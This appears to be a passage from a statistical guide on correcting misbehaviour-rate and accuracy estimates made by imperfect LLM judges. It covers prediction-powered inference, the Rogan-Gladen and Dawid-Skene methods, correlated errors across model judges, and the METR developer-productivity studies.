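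| The 400 transcripts | Experts flag | Experts do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 22% | 9% | 31% |
| Judge does not | 2% | 67% | 69% |
| Total | 24% | 76% | 100% |

In this sample the judge's rate is 7 points higher than the experts'. Subtracting 7 points from the judge's rate for all 10,000 transcripts gives a corrected rate of 23%. If f is the judge's label and Y the experts' label, each 1 for a flagged transcript and 0 otherwise, then

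corrected mean = mean of f over all cases + mean of (Y − f) over the validation sample.

Real corrections can be much larger. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) describes a model that flagged signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of 2,977 UK police logs. After people reviewed a selection of its labels, the adjusted figure was 5.0%, with a 95% range of 3.7% to 6.5%.

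### Why the judge's bias cancels out

Random selection means that the judge's average in the sample equals, in expectation, its average over all cases. The expected value of the corrected mean is therefore

E[f] + E[Y] − E[f] = E[Y],

whatever mistakes the judge makes. A judge that flagged every transcript would give 100% + (24% − 100%) = 24%, which is simply the experts' own figure.

Bad judging makes the result less precise, though. The standard error is approximately

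√[var(Y − f)/n + var(f)/N],

where n is the number of expert labels and N the number of judge labels. The experts and the judge disagree on 11% of transcripts, so var(Y − f) is 0.11 − 0.07², or 0.105, and the standard error is √(0.105/400 + 0.21/10,000), or 1.7 points. The 400 expert labels alone would give 2.1 points, and experts working without the judge would need about 640 labels to reach 1.7. (The formula treats the two averages as independent. Because the 400 transcripts are among the 10,000, it slightly overstates the error.)

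Almost all of the remaining error comes from the first term, so having the judge read a million more transcripts would reduce the error only to 1.6 points. If the judge's labels were coin flips, the error would rise to 3.3 points, which is worse than ignoring the judge.

### What the correction requires

As in an audit, every case must have a known, nonzero chance of receiving an expert label. Egami and Shin (2026) explain in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that these methods assume nothing about the AI's errors, but they need high-quality labels and control over which cases receive them.

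The expert labels also have to be accurate, because their average error carries over in full to the corrected mean. If the experts miss one in ten of the bad transcripts and raise no false alarms, their 24% corresponds to a true rate of 26.7%, and adding more judge labels won't reduce that error. Dell and Rambachan warn that validation labels with arbitrary errors of their own can't correct arbitrary errors in AI labels. They advise keeping the validation sample small enough for researchers to supervise closely.

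Finally, the judge must not have learned from the same 400 labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) makes this independence a condition of valid results. If an evaluator rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the experts on those transcripts, the judge will look more accurate there than it is elsewhere, so the correction will be too small. The simplest remedy is to tune the prompt on other transcripts. When labels are scarce, an evaluator can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023), which rotates the labels between training a model and correcting it. This gives more precise results than setting aside some of the labels for training.

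### From survey validation to prediction-powered inference

Economists developed the approach for surveys long before language models. Dell and Rambachan trace it to Bound and Krueger's 1991 work on errors in reported earnings, and to later econometric papers that used a small validated sample to correct estimates from a large, error-prone one. Statisticians arrived at the same procedure by treating expert labels as missing data. Experts could label every transcript but have labeled only 400, and the judge supplies a guess for the rest.

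*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) brought the approach to machine learning. Its confidence intervals require no assumptions about the model that makes the predictions, and its framework also covers quantiles and regression coefficients. In the same year, Egami and others proposed design-based supervised learning for social scientists who use AI to label text. In *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data*, Carlson and Dell (2025) show that these methods are special cases of the older missing-data theory. They call their own version MAR-S ("Missing At Random Structured Data"). The table follows their comparison.

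| Method | Can experts label some cases more often than others? | Can the evaluator estimate unknown selection chances? | Does it cover totals built from many labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference | No | No | No |
| Design-based supervised learning | Yes | No | No |
| MAR-S | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column matters when experts can check single cases but the analysis uses a summary of many. Economists, for example, can check individual newspaper articles but want to study a yearly index of policy uncertainty. Carlson and Dell first correct each year's average. The remaining error is roughly classical, so a standard adjustment for attenuation can correct for it. An evaluator could do the same with monthly misbehaviour rates before testing whether they predict user complaints.

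### How many expert labels the judge is worth

The corrected mean takes the judge's verdicts at full strength, which is rarely the best use of them. A more general version is

mean of Y in the sample + λ × (mean of f over all cases − mean of f in the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the corrected mean, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a way to choose λ from the data and reported that the resulting estimate is essentially never worse than with either of those settings.

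For yes/no labels, the best λ is the share of the judge's flags that experts agree with, minus the share of its passes that experts would flag. In the example, experts agreed with 22 of every 31 flags (71%) and flagged 2 of every 69 transcripts the judge had passed (3%), so the best λ is 0.68. With this weight, each flag from the judge counts as 0.71 of a bad transcript and each pass as 0.03. The judge flagged 30% of the 10,000 transcripts, so the estimated share of bad transcripts is 0.30 × 22/31 + 0.70 × 2/69, or 23.3%.

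The effective sample size is the number of expert labels that would give the same precision without a judge. Dell and Rambachan give a formula for it. If n of N cases have expert labels, and ρ is the correlation between the expert's label and the judge's, then with the best weight

effective sample size = n × N / [n + (N − n)(1 − ρ²)].

Here ρ is 0.74 and ρ² is 0.54, so the 400 expert labels have an effective sample size of 400 × 10,000 / (400 + 9,600 × 0.46), or about 840. Having the judge read more transcripts cannot raise this above n/(1 − ρ²), which is about 880. Nobody knows ρ before the experts start work, but a pilot of 50 or 100 labels gives a rough estimate. Dell and Rambachan suggest that a couple of hundred careful labels are often enough for a yes/no question if the AI is reasonably accurate.

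### The older correction from error rates

Medical researchers have long used a different correction for imperfect screening tests, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It starts from the judge's false negative rate (FN) and false positive rate (FP), and reverses the calculation that predicts what an error-prone survey will report:

corrected rate = (share flagged − FP) / (1 − FN − FP).

In the 400 transcripts, the false negative rate is 2/24, or 8.3%, and the false positive rate is 9/76, or 11.8%. Correcting the observed rate of 30% for these errors gives (0.30 − 0.118) / (1 − 0.083 − 0.118), or about 22.7%.

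| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Expert labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 30% | 0.5 points | None would reproduce its bias |
| 400 expert labels alone | 24% | 2.1 points | 400 |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 22.7% | 2.0 points | About 440 |
| Corrected mean | 23% | 1.7 points | About 640 |
| Corrected mean with the best weight | 23.3% | 1.5 points | About 840 |

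All three corrections use the same labels, but Rogan and Gladen's gains little from the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, Rogan and Gladen's correction is always less precise than the corrected mean unless the judge is perfect. It loses precision because it divides by 1 − FN − FP, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The worse the judge, the more this division magnifies every error. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan and Gladen's confidence intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the best-weighted method.

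The formula also fails completely when the judge never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tests judges on conversations with transaction agents, includes a set where this happened. Zero flags are compatible with almost any true fault rate if the judge misses most faults. The corrected mean would still work, because it would equal the experts' own rate.

### When error rates do not transfer

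The one advantage of Rogan and Gladen's method is that an evaluator can reuse the judge's error rates. If the judge flags 40% of next month's transcripts and its error rates have not changed, the formula gives a misbehaviour rate of 35.3% without new expert labels. Subtracting last month's 7 points would give 33%, which is too low because the gap between judge and experts depends on how common misbehaviour is.

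The saving depends on the judge's error rates staying the same. Suppose a new version of the system misbehaves just as often, in 24% of transcripts, but writes in a style that raises the judge's false positive rate from 11.8% to 15%. The judge would flag 33.4% of transcripts instead of 31%, and correcting that figure with the old error rates would give an estimate of 27%. The correction would therefore enlarge the false increase from 2.4 points to 3.

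Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a far worse case on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate in biology than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges were both much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. One of them, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
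|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan and Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan and Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Using shared error rates made a wrong answer much worse, and the confidence intervals excluded the true value. Using separate error rates avoided this false confidence but produced intervals around 100 points wide. Only PPI++ put the right model ahead, and it exaggerated the lead. Fiedler attributes the remaining problems to the judges' poor quality. An unlucky set of validation labels could also have contributed, since the method is unbiased only on average over many random draws.

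Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. A small difference doesn't guarantee that shared error rates will give an accurate comparison. In mathematics, the models were almost equally accurate and the judges' J values did not differ detectably, yet correcting with shared error rates still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero.

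Researchers sometimes have to assume that a correction estimated on one group also works for another, because they lack labels for the second group. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a model to decide whether points from two reviews of a scientific paper are similar. The calibration set was built around AI-written reviews, but the study also applies the correction to pairs of human reviewers. It calls the idea that the correction carries over "a plausible but untested assumption".

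Correcting each group separately is safer, though it may show that the data support only weak conclusions. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer's results differed by 11.3 points between two test conditions. Correcting the conditions separately reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with an interval that included zero. The difference was 7.0 points when a language-model rater labelled every case.

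### Sampling rare cases

Error rates are especially hard to use for correcting a judge's labels when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 is bad, and the judge catches every bad one but also flags 1% of the good ones. The judge then raises about ten false alarms for every real case. If the evaluator estimates the false positive rate at 1.1% instead of 1.0%, the corrected rate of bad transcripts drops to zero.

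*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searches police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, which appears in about one in 1,000 reports. The paper applies the correction only within a group of likely reports, where the rate is about a thousand times higher. This makes the arithmetic stable but misses cases outside the group, just as an evaluator who reads only transcripts containing a keyword misses cases in the rest.

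A better design gives every transcript some chance of selection, and a higher chance where the judge is more likely to be wrong. The correction then weights each difference by the inverse of its selection probability, π:

corrected mean = (1/N) × [sum of f over all cases + sum of (Y − f)/π over the validation sample].

Suppose the judge sorts 10,000 transcripts into three groups and flags only those that look clearly bad. The evaluator doesn't know the third column and can afford 400 expert labels.

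| Judge's opinion | Transcripts | Truly bad | Experts read | Each one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly fine | 9,000 | 90 | 250 | 36 |
| Unsure | 800 | 200 | 100 | 8 |
| Clearly bad | 200 | 180 | 50 | 4 |

A simple random sample of 400 would include only about 32 of the unsure transcripts, where the judge makes most of its mistakes. The corrected mean would have a standard error of about 0.87 points around the true rate of 4.7%. The selection in the table reduces the standard error to about 0.67 points, which would take 680 labels with a simple random sample. Experts still need to read the most transcripts from the clearly fine group, because even a small error rate among 9,000 transcripts produces many errors. As in the earlier monitoring example, the result would depend heavily on a few cases, in this case the two or three bad transcripts that experts would expect to find while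 reading that group.

The evaluator cannot directly observe how difficult a transcript is for the judge, so they need a stand-in. Dell and Rambachan suggest the model's own uncertainty, disagreement among several models, or a numerical measure of how close a text is to the topic of interest. The evaluator should calculate the stand-in before the experts begin and record each transcript's probability of selection.

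### Limits on what a judge can save

Evaluators often most want a judge when testing a new model that is better than any existing one, but a judge is of limited help in that case. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate at judging than the tested model is at the task, an unbiased correction can at most halve the number of expert labels needed for a given precision, however many outputs the judge labels. The result assumes yes/no labels, simple random sampling and no prior knowledge of the judge's error rates.

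For example, suppose a model fails 100 of 1,000 questions, and the judge gives a wrong verdict on 100. At best, the judge flags every failure and all its mistakes are false alarms, so half of its 200 flags are wrong. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is then 0.44, and each expert label combined with the judge's verdicts is as informative as 1.8 expert labels alone. If the judge instead misses 50 failures and raises 50 false alarms, that figure falls to 1.25.

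The gain in the earlier example was slightly more than a factor of two because the judge was wrong about 11% of the transcripts, while the system misbehaved in 24%. Dorner and colleagues also show that if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the tested model, with ε no greater than 1, the limit becomes 2/ε. Here the limit is about 4.4, roughly twice the actual gain.

Actual savings are usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain for several judges on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, and for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers. With yes/no verdicts, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using probabilities instead of verdicts increased the gain slightly. In the earlier studies they review, corrections rarely increased the effective sample size by more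 than 50%.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of expert labels needed. If a model succeeds 95% of the time and a judge passes 95% of its answers at random, the judge agrees with the truth in 90.5% of cases and has no overall bias. But its verdicts don't help identify which answers are wrong, so the evaluator needs as many expert labels as they would without the judge.

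Later results are compatible with the limit. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a corrected judge can be more precise than human labels alone, mainly when the judge is accurate and the true rate is near 50%. Chen and colleagues tested corrections on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. They kept the human choices for a tenth of each dataset, or 41 to 49 comparisons, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, with J values of only 0.14 to 0.46. The best methods gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan and Gladen's method. By the usual formula, the human choices alone would give intervals of about 24 to 26 points, so there is no sign that these judges reduced the number of human labels needed.

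Dorner and colleagues point out several ways around the limit. Checking an answer may be much easier than producing it, or developers may have enough data to train a specialised judge. Sampling difficult cases more heavily may also help, although in their tests dividing the cases into groups rarely raised the gain above two. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead adds assumptions, building the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate under constraints. If the constraints are correct, they can replace some expert labels, but an evaluator who takes them from older models runs the same risk as one who reuses error rates.

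## Combining several imperfect labels when none can be trusted

The corrected mean needs accurate expert labels for a random sample of cases. Dell and Rambachan point out that such labels are sometimes unavailable, because every way of measuring the answer is noisy or because careful measurement costs too much. An evaluator may then have three model judges' verdicts on each transcript and nothing to check them against. The researchers who compared survey answers with tax records faced a similar problem and treated true earnings as a hidden quantity that both sources could measure with error. An older statistical model does the same for categorical labels.

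### The Dawid-Skene model

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate labellers' error rates without knowing the right answers. In their model, every case has a hidden true answer, and every labeller has an error table that lists the probability of each possible label for each possible true answer. For a yes/no question, the table needs only a false negative rate and a false positive rate. They also assumed conditional independence, which means that the labellers' mistakes are unrelated once the true answer is known.

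A computer can fit the model by going back and forth between the answers and the tables.

1. Take the majority label as a provisional answer for each case.
2. Estimate each labeller's error table by comparing their labels with the provisional answers.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to accurate labellers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

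To see how step 3 works, suppose that half of all transcripts contain misbehaviour, and that judges A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, whatever the true answer. A flags a transcript, and B and C pass it. The odds that it contains misbehaviour are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.3 / 0.7) = 0.96,

or almost even. A majority vote would have passed the transcript without any sign of doubt.

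It may seem impossible to learn these accuracies without a single reference label, but the rates at which the judges agree contain enough information. For two judges who err independently and have accuracies a₁ and a₂, the earlier formula for agreement between experts becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

A and B agree on 74% of transcripts, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the one that does not gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which equals (2a − 1)², where a is A's accuracy. The square root is 0.8, so A's accuracy is 90%. Two judges would not be enough, because there would be only one agreement rate and two unknown accuracies.

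If false positive and false negative rates differ, there are seven unknowns: two error rates for each of the three judges, and the share of cases where the true answer is "yes". Three yes/no labels can form eight patterns whose shares add up to 100%, so the data provide seven free numbers, just enough to estimate the unknowns. But the votes would look the same if the true answers were swapped and every judge were wrong as often as it now seems to be right, so the evaluator has to assume that at least one judge does better than chance.

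### Three judges with a shared blind spot

The calculation goes wrong when the judges make the same mistakes. In the table below, each of three judges is 80% accurate, and the two answers are equally common and equally hard. In the right-hand column, all three judges are wrong on the same 15% of items. On the rest, their errors are independent and each is right 94% of the time, which keeps each judge's overall accuracy at 80%.

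| | Independent errors | Shared failure on 15% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Items with a unanimous verdict | 52% | 86% |
| Majority verdicts that are right | 90% | 84% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 1.5% | 17% |
| Accuracy the model infers for each judge | 80% | 95% |

The shared blind spot makes the panel worse, but it raises the agreement between any two judges from 68% of items to 91%. The Dawid-Skene model attributes the extra agreement to accuracy, so it would estimate that the majority is right 99% of the time. The evaluator could not discover this mistake by checking how well the model fits, because independent judges who were each 95% accurate would produce exactly the same pattern of votes.

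### How often language models err together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
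| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Faulty benchmarks may explain part of this pattern. If a reference label is wrong, every model that gives the correct answer counts as making the same error, and accurate models give the correct answer most often.

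Conditional independence concerns how often judges are wrong about the same items, which is not quite the same as how often they choose the same wrong option. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) gives figures that allow a direct check of it. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 each judged whether 1,000 chatbot responses were toxic, and experts had settled the true answers. All three models were wrong on about 107 responses, mostly toxic ones that none of them flagged, whereas independent errors would have produced about 30. Of the 533 unanimous verdicts, 20% were wrong, an even higher share than in the invented example.

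Larger panels can also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. If the models' errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

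Kohli summarises the loss with an effective number of judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Here ρ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The Dawid-Skene model and voting weighted by accuracy recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even when Kohli gave them the reference labels. Some of the apparent errors may be legitimate disagreement, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people interpret differently.

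Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. By Kohli's formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The three judges in the invented example, whose errors have a correlation of 0.71, are equivalent to 1.2.

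Shared errors also make comparisons look too certain. In a separate experiment with ten judges, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of responses from one category of a benchmark. In 28% of these draws, the difference between the preferred and rejected responses was significant when a test treated all 1,000 votes as separate observations, but not when a test treated each pair as one observation. In two other categories, this happened in at most 2% of draws.

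Dell and Rambachan cite two studies as evidence that errors are strongly correlated in economic measurement. One is the toxicity analysis, and the other is *Large Language Models* (2024), in which Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan had five GPT models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news for a company, using nine prompts each. They then estimated how the labels related to the company's later share price. The size and sign of the estimates changed with the model and the prompt, and the same happened with 10,000 bills from the US Congress. This is evidence of systematic error more than of shared error, though models' labels can differ enough to reverse a conclusion and still share enough mistakes to make their agreement misleading.

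### Independence among similar texts

Judges often make mistakes on the same texts because some texts are hard for all of them. Egami and Shin therefore assume that judges' errors are independent only among texts with the same true answer and similar observed features, such as length, language and writing style. Text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, can capture many of these features.

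Suppose three judges are each right on 95% of easy texts and 65% of hard ones, and half of the texts are hard. The Dawid-Skene model would overestimate their accuracy at 84%, because they tend to make their mistakes on the same texts, the hard ones. Fitting the model separately to easy and hard texts would give the correct figures, which average 80%. This works only if the judges are better than chance in each group. If they are nearly always wrong about sarcastic complaints, for example, separating those complaints from the other texts will show only that the judges agree on them.

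Egami and Shin's method estimates each labeller's false negative rate (FN) and false positive rate (FP) for texts with given features. It then replaces each label, recorded as 1 or 0, with

M = (label − FP) / (1 − FN − FP).

This is Rogan and Gladen's correction applied to a single label. A value of M can be below 0 or above 1, but on average it equals the true answer. For three labellers, the method combines the values as

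M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃.

The combination protects against small mistakes in the estimated error rates. Suppose the true answer is 1, but a mistake makes M₁ average 1.1 while the other two average 1. The combined value is then 1.1 + 1.1 + 1 − 2.2, which is still 1. If M₂ also averages 1.1, the result is 0.99.

Egami and Shin suggest several tests of the independence assumption. With three yes/no labellers, an evaluator cannot test it from the votes alone, because estimating the model's seven unknowns uses up all seven independent vote frequencies. Four labellers supply 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, so an evaluator can check whether the fitted model reproduces the observed patterns of votes, or repeat the analysis with different sets of three labellers and see whether the results agree. If some expert labels are available, the evaluator can test directly whether the labellers err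 on the same cases.

Passing these tests does not prove independence. Suppose a fourth judge with the same blind spot joined the three in the earlier example. Two-two splits would occur on 1.6% of items, while a model that assumed independence would predict about 1.3%. Detecting that difference would take thousands of items.

Egami and Shin tested their method in a simulation where its assumption was true. They used the characteristics of 12,973 political advertisements, but simulated the true labels and the labellers' errors so that the errors were independent given those characteristics. They then estimated how the tone of advertisements differed between Facebook and television. With three labellers, 95% confidence intervals based on a majority vote contained the true value in 1.8% of runs, compared with 94.8% for their method. With 15 labellers, the majority vote's intervals contained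 the true value in 53.8% of runs.

The second test used real model errors, which need not be independent. Experts had recorded whether each of 1,412 online complaints from China accused prefecture-level officials of wrongdoing. The analysis estimated how such an accusation affected the chance that officials would report the complaint to their superiors. GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama 4 supplied the imperfect labels. The last column shows how often the 95% intervals contained the benchmark in repeated resampling.

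| Source of labels | Expert labels used | Estimated effect | Intervals containing the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (the benchmark) | 1,412 | −1.04 | |
| A single model | 0 | −1.87 to −0.39 | 15% to 57% |
| Egami and Shin's method | 0 | −0.84 | 86% |
| Design-based supervised learning | 500 | −1.28 | 98% |

The method did far better than trusting any one model, but its intervals missed the benchmark 14% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Shared errors are a likely reason, especially since two of the three labellers were GPT models. Egami and Shin themselves advise combining the answers of models from one family into a single label and treating those models as one labeller.

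### Bounds without independence

Other methods, such as the one in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), model the dependence between judges, so they replace independence with a different assumption. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer allow any dependence. They prove that, without outside information, the share of true cases could then be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because any set of votes could have come from judges whose votes are unrelated to the truth. Assuming that true cases get at least as many "yes" votes as the others doesn't narrow this range.

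It does help to know a minimum level of accuracy for each judge. Suppose a judge flags a share m of all cases, and outside evidence shows that it flags at least a share a of the true cases and passes at least a share b of the others. If θ is the share of true cases, the judge must flag at least aθ of all cases, so θ cannot exceed m/a. The judge can flag at most all the true cases and a share 1 − b of the rest, which gives a lower limit:

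(m + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ m / a.

In the toxicity data, GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of responses. Using the expert labels, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer conservatively estimated that it flagged at least 75.5% of the toxic responses and left at least 82.3% of the non-toxic ones unflagged. Between 46.8% and 74.4% of the responses were therefore toxic, and the true share was 65.0%. The other two models' ranges contained GPT-4's, so they didn't narrow it. Recording only how many models flagged each response, and not which ones, would have widened the range to between 30.8% and 78.8%.

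An evaluator with 1,000 expert labels from the same set of responses doesn't need these bounds, because they can estimate the share to within about three percentage points from the labels alone. The bounds are more useful when the expert labels come from another dataset and the evaluator is willing to assume that the minimum accuracies still hold.

Dell and Rambachan also recommend reporting a breakdown value, which is how large a violation of an assumption would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Suppose again that three equally accurate judges are unanimous on 86% of items, and an evaluator wants to claim that their majority is right at least 90% of the time. If the judges fail together on some share of items and err independently on the rest, the claim is true only if that share is below about 9%. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 were all wrong on 11% of the toxicity responses, so the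 evaluator would need evidence that the new judges fail together less often.

### Mixing sources and exposing shared errors

Adding a different kind of source usually helps more than adding another of the same kind. In Kohli's panel, the last four of the nine judges added only 0.22 to the effective number. Hossain and colleagues tested several combinations on the same 400 pairs of responses.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority right |
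|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding the five weak models to the six strong ones doubled the effective number and slightly improved the majority vote. But the three best judges alone did better still, so a high effective number does not make up for lower accuracy. On 300 pairs about safety, where the strong models were much less accurate, the vote of all eleven was the best of those tested.

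It is not always obvious which sources will make different errors. Hossain and colleagues found that strong models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. Changing the prompt style made no measurable difference on the main benchmark. It is more promising to combine sources that fail for different reasons, such as a test suite, which misses inputs nobody tried, and a tired reviewer, who overlooks details. Egami and Shin suggest adding human annotators even if they are less accurate than the models, provided they cannot see the other labels. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models.

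Part of the budget should still go to a validation sample checked by experts, even a small one. The sample should include randomly chosen unanimous verdicts, because checking only the cases on which the judges disagree would miss every error they all share, as in discrepant analysis. In the example with the shared blind spot, checking 100 unanimous verdicts would reveal about 17 mistakes, while the Dawid-Skene model predicts almost none. If the experts found no mistakes in 100, the true error rate among unanimous verdicts would probably be below 3%.

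If the sample also includes disagreements, the evaluator can calculate a corrected mean from it. Egami and Shin show how to use their method's output in this calculation instead of a single judge's predictions, which can make the result more precise.

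## When a cheap signal ranks systems wrongly

Evaluators often care less about a system's exact success rate than about which of two systems is better. A cheap signal, such as a user's thumbs-up or a model judge's verdict, can rank the two correctly even if it is often wrong, provided its error rates are the same for both.

### Equal and unequal error rates

When a judge has the same false negative and false positive rates for two systems, the difference between their scores is the true difference multiplied by Youden's J. The judge understates the difference but still ranks the systems correctly if it does better than chance. If the error rates differ between the systems, the ranking can be wrong.

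| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 60% | 65% |
| Right answers that the judge passes | 95% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that the judge passes | 30% | 10% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 85% | 90% |
| Score | 69% | 62% |

B is actually better by 5 points, but the judge's scores put A ahead by 7. The evaluator could not have detected this error from the judge's overall accuracy. If the judge had passed A's right and wrong answers at the same rates as B's, A would have scored 58% and trailed by 4 points. A small change would be enough to close that gap, since the systems would tie if the judge passed 20% of A's wrong answers instead of 10%.

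Adding questions makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking. With 100 questions per system, the standard error of A's lead is about 7 points, so a cautious evaluator would ignore the lead. With 10,000 questions it is 0.7 points, and the evaluator would be almost certain that A is better. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone* (Schultzberg, 2026) makes the same argument about product teams that test a change offline before releasing it. If the judge is equally accurate on the old and new versions, its errors only rescale the measured improvement, but unequal accuracy can make an improvement look like a decline.

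### Developers' estimates of time saved

Self-reports of productivity compare a person's work with AI tools to the same person's work without them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR that tested such self-reports. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in mature projects they knew well, with AI use randomly allowed or disallowed for each task.

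| | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Recorded times | +19% |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it took about 80. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they reported.

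The recorded times also came from the developers, who logged how long each task took. The developers went wrong in estimating how long the work would have taken under conditions they had not experienced, which is harder. The trial didn't need that estimate, because it compared tasks done with AI to similar tasks done without it.

METR (2026) ran a second experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first study took 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%), and the new recruits took 4% less (−15% to +9%). METR thinks developers had become faster with AI by then, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One participant finished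 none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition. Others ran several agents at once and could not easily say how long each task took.

METR expects the missing tasks to be those where AI helps most, which would make its estimates a lower bound on the benefit. That argument rests partly on developers' expectations, and developers in the first study expected AI to speed them up when it actually slowed them down. The argument may still be right, because people can overstate how much AI helps in general and still know which of their tasks it helps with most.

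METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. Speed can exceed value because people take on extra tasks that AI makes quick but matter little. In retrospect, the median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The two results concern different people and outcomes, so they don't strictly conflict. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

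These reports would rank AI tools correctly only if users of every tool exaggerated by the same amount, which is doubtful. Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains, and METR's own staff reported the smallest of any group. The staff may have been more realistic because they knew about the trial, they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less. A company that ranked coding tools by its employees' reports could not tell whether a tool ranked higher because it was better or because its users were more enthusiastic.

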